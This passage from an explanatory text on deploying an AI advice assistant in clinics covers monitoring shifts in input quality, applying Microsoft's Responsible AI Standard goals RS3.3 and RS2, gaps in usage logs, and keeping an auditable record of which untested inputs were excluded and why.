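Nobody at the clinics approves changes in patients' phones, so staff would have to detect them by monitoring. They can also monitor the mix of inputs. Suppose the repaired assistant gives wrong advice on 7% of poor photos and 2% of ordinary messages. Each percentage point of contacts that shifts from ordinary messages to poor photos then adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate of wrong advice. The expected upper bound on that rate in the test plan was about 2.8%, and the limit was 3%, so the share of poor photos could rise from 2% to about 6% before the upper bound exceeded the limit.

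The clinics should react well before that. If staff check a random 1,000 contacts each month and the true share of poor photos is 2%, they will find about 20, and they will find 30 or more by chance in roughly one month in 50. The clinics could therefore reopen the assessment whenever staff find at least 30, with few false alarms. If the share had reached 6%, staff would find about 60, so this rule would almost certainly detect the increase.

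#### Goal RS3.3 as a worked rule

Microsoft's goal RS3.3 sets out what to do after somebody identifies a new use, a new critical operational factor or a change in a factor's supported range. The team has to decide whether the existing system can support it, whether it needs additional work, or whether the team will not support it. Take the messaging app, which compresses photos more than the clinics' upload form does:

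1. *Identify the change.* Photo quality is an operational factor with an acceptable range, and photos from the app may fall outside it.
2. *Choose an outcome.* The team sends 200 photos both ways and compares the advice. If the app makes no difference, the existing system may be enough. If small spots disappear, the provider has to do more work or the clinics have to refuse photos from the app.
3. *If the answer is yes, evaluate.* The team tests the updated system under its evaluation plan, adds any new intended use to the impact assessment and publishes the new information for customers. RS3.3 requires the evaluation even when the team believes that the existing system can cope.
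4. *If the answer is no, say so.* The team adds the use to the list of unsupported uses in the customer documentation.

The last step is the weak one because the customer is the clinic group, and a patient who sends a photo through the app will never read the provider's documentation. The rule doesn't require anyone to block the input or offer an alternative, so the clinics have to add that themselves. The rule also takes effect only after somebody has identified a change. Other parts of goal RS3 make that more likely by requiring a written monitoring plan and ways for customers and the public to report problems.

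A reassessment takes weeks, but an overnight software update could spoil photos immediately. Goal RS2 therefore requires a team to document how long it would take to turn off a feature or restore the previous version. The clinics could turn off advice on photos, keep the upload form and send every photo to a nurse until the reassessment is finished.

### What monitoring can miss

Usage logs leave out people who give up, and an input check makes this worse. In the refusal example, the check reduces the number of poor photos from 2,000 a month to the 700 that the form accepts. A dashboard that counts only accepted photos would show the share of poor photos falling by almost two-thirds, even though patients were taking no better photos. The rule about 30 poor photos in 1,000 contacts would then never take effect. The sample has to include uploads that the form rejected and contacts that patients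 abandoned.

A log of rejected photos leaves out people who never submit a photo. For example, a receptionist might tell older patients not to bother with the photo form. That may be good advice, but the clinics need to know about it, and they would have to ask the reception staff.

Even careful monitoring can leave out the hardest cases. Brant and colleagues checked Google's system by sampling about 400 images each quarter, but they included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus. A system may well be least reliable on the images that experts disagree about. The clinics could keep these images in the sample and report their results separately.

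Each month, staff could phone 50 randomly chosen patients who had a photo rejected and didn't send another, ask whether they got help elsewhere, and offer an appointment if the problem remains. With the patients' permission, the clinics could also check whether any later needed urgent care.

### The record of exclusions

An auditor who arrives a year later should be able to start from the original list of candidate variations and find what happened to each one. If the list has 50 entries and the team fully tested five, the record should account for the other 45. It should also include any of the five that failed. Three entries might look like this:

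| | Poor photos | Stammered calls | Satellite phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Tested and failed | Too few cases | Not tested |
| Evidence | Wrong advice in 48 of 400 tests | No failures in 40 calls; upper bound 7.2% | None in a random sample of 1,000 calls; upper bound 0.3% of calls |
| Decision | Nurse reviews within one hour | Receptionists take the calls | Nurse takes any call identified as satellite |
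| Remaining risk | The check misses about a third of poor photos | Callers whose stammer nobody notices | Calls that nobody identifies |
| Decided by | Medical director, on the team's advice | Medical director, after meeting people who stammer | Service manager |
| Reopen when | The photo model or upload form changes, or poor photos reach 3% of contacts | The clinics find enough volunteers | A later sample contains such a call |

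The status row matters because "excluded" could mean any of the three statuses, which justify different amounts of caution. The clinics know that the assistant handles poor photos badly but know almost nothing about how it handles satellite calls. Each entry also needs a date, the version of the assistant, and a link to the test results or the sample the figures came from. If an input was excluded because of cost, the record should include that reason and the estimated cost, so that someone can reconsider when testing gets cheaper.

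The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to do so and not be the person who ran out of time to test it. Microsoft's Standard requires teams to consult reviewers named in the impact assessment when a system no longer meets its targets, and to document the process, results and conclusions. The clinics' record should also include objections. If the speech therapist argued that receptionists would cut off callers who stammer just as the assistant did, an auditor needs to see that argument and the medical director's reply.
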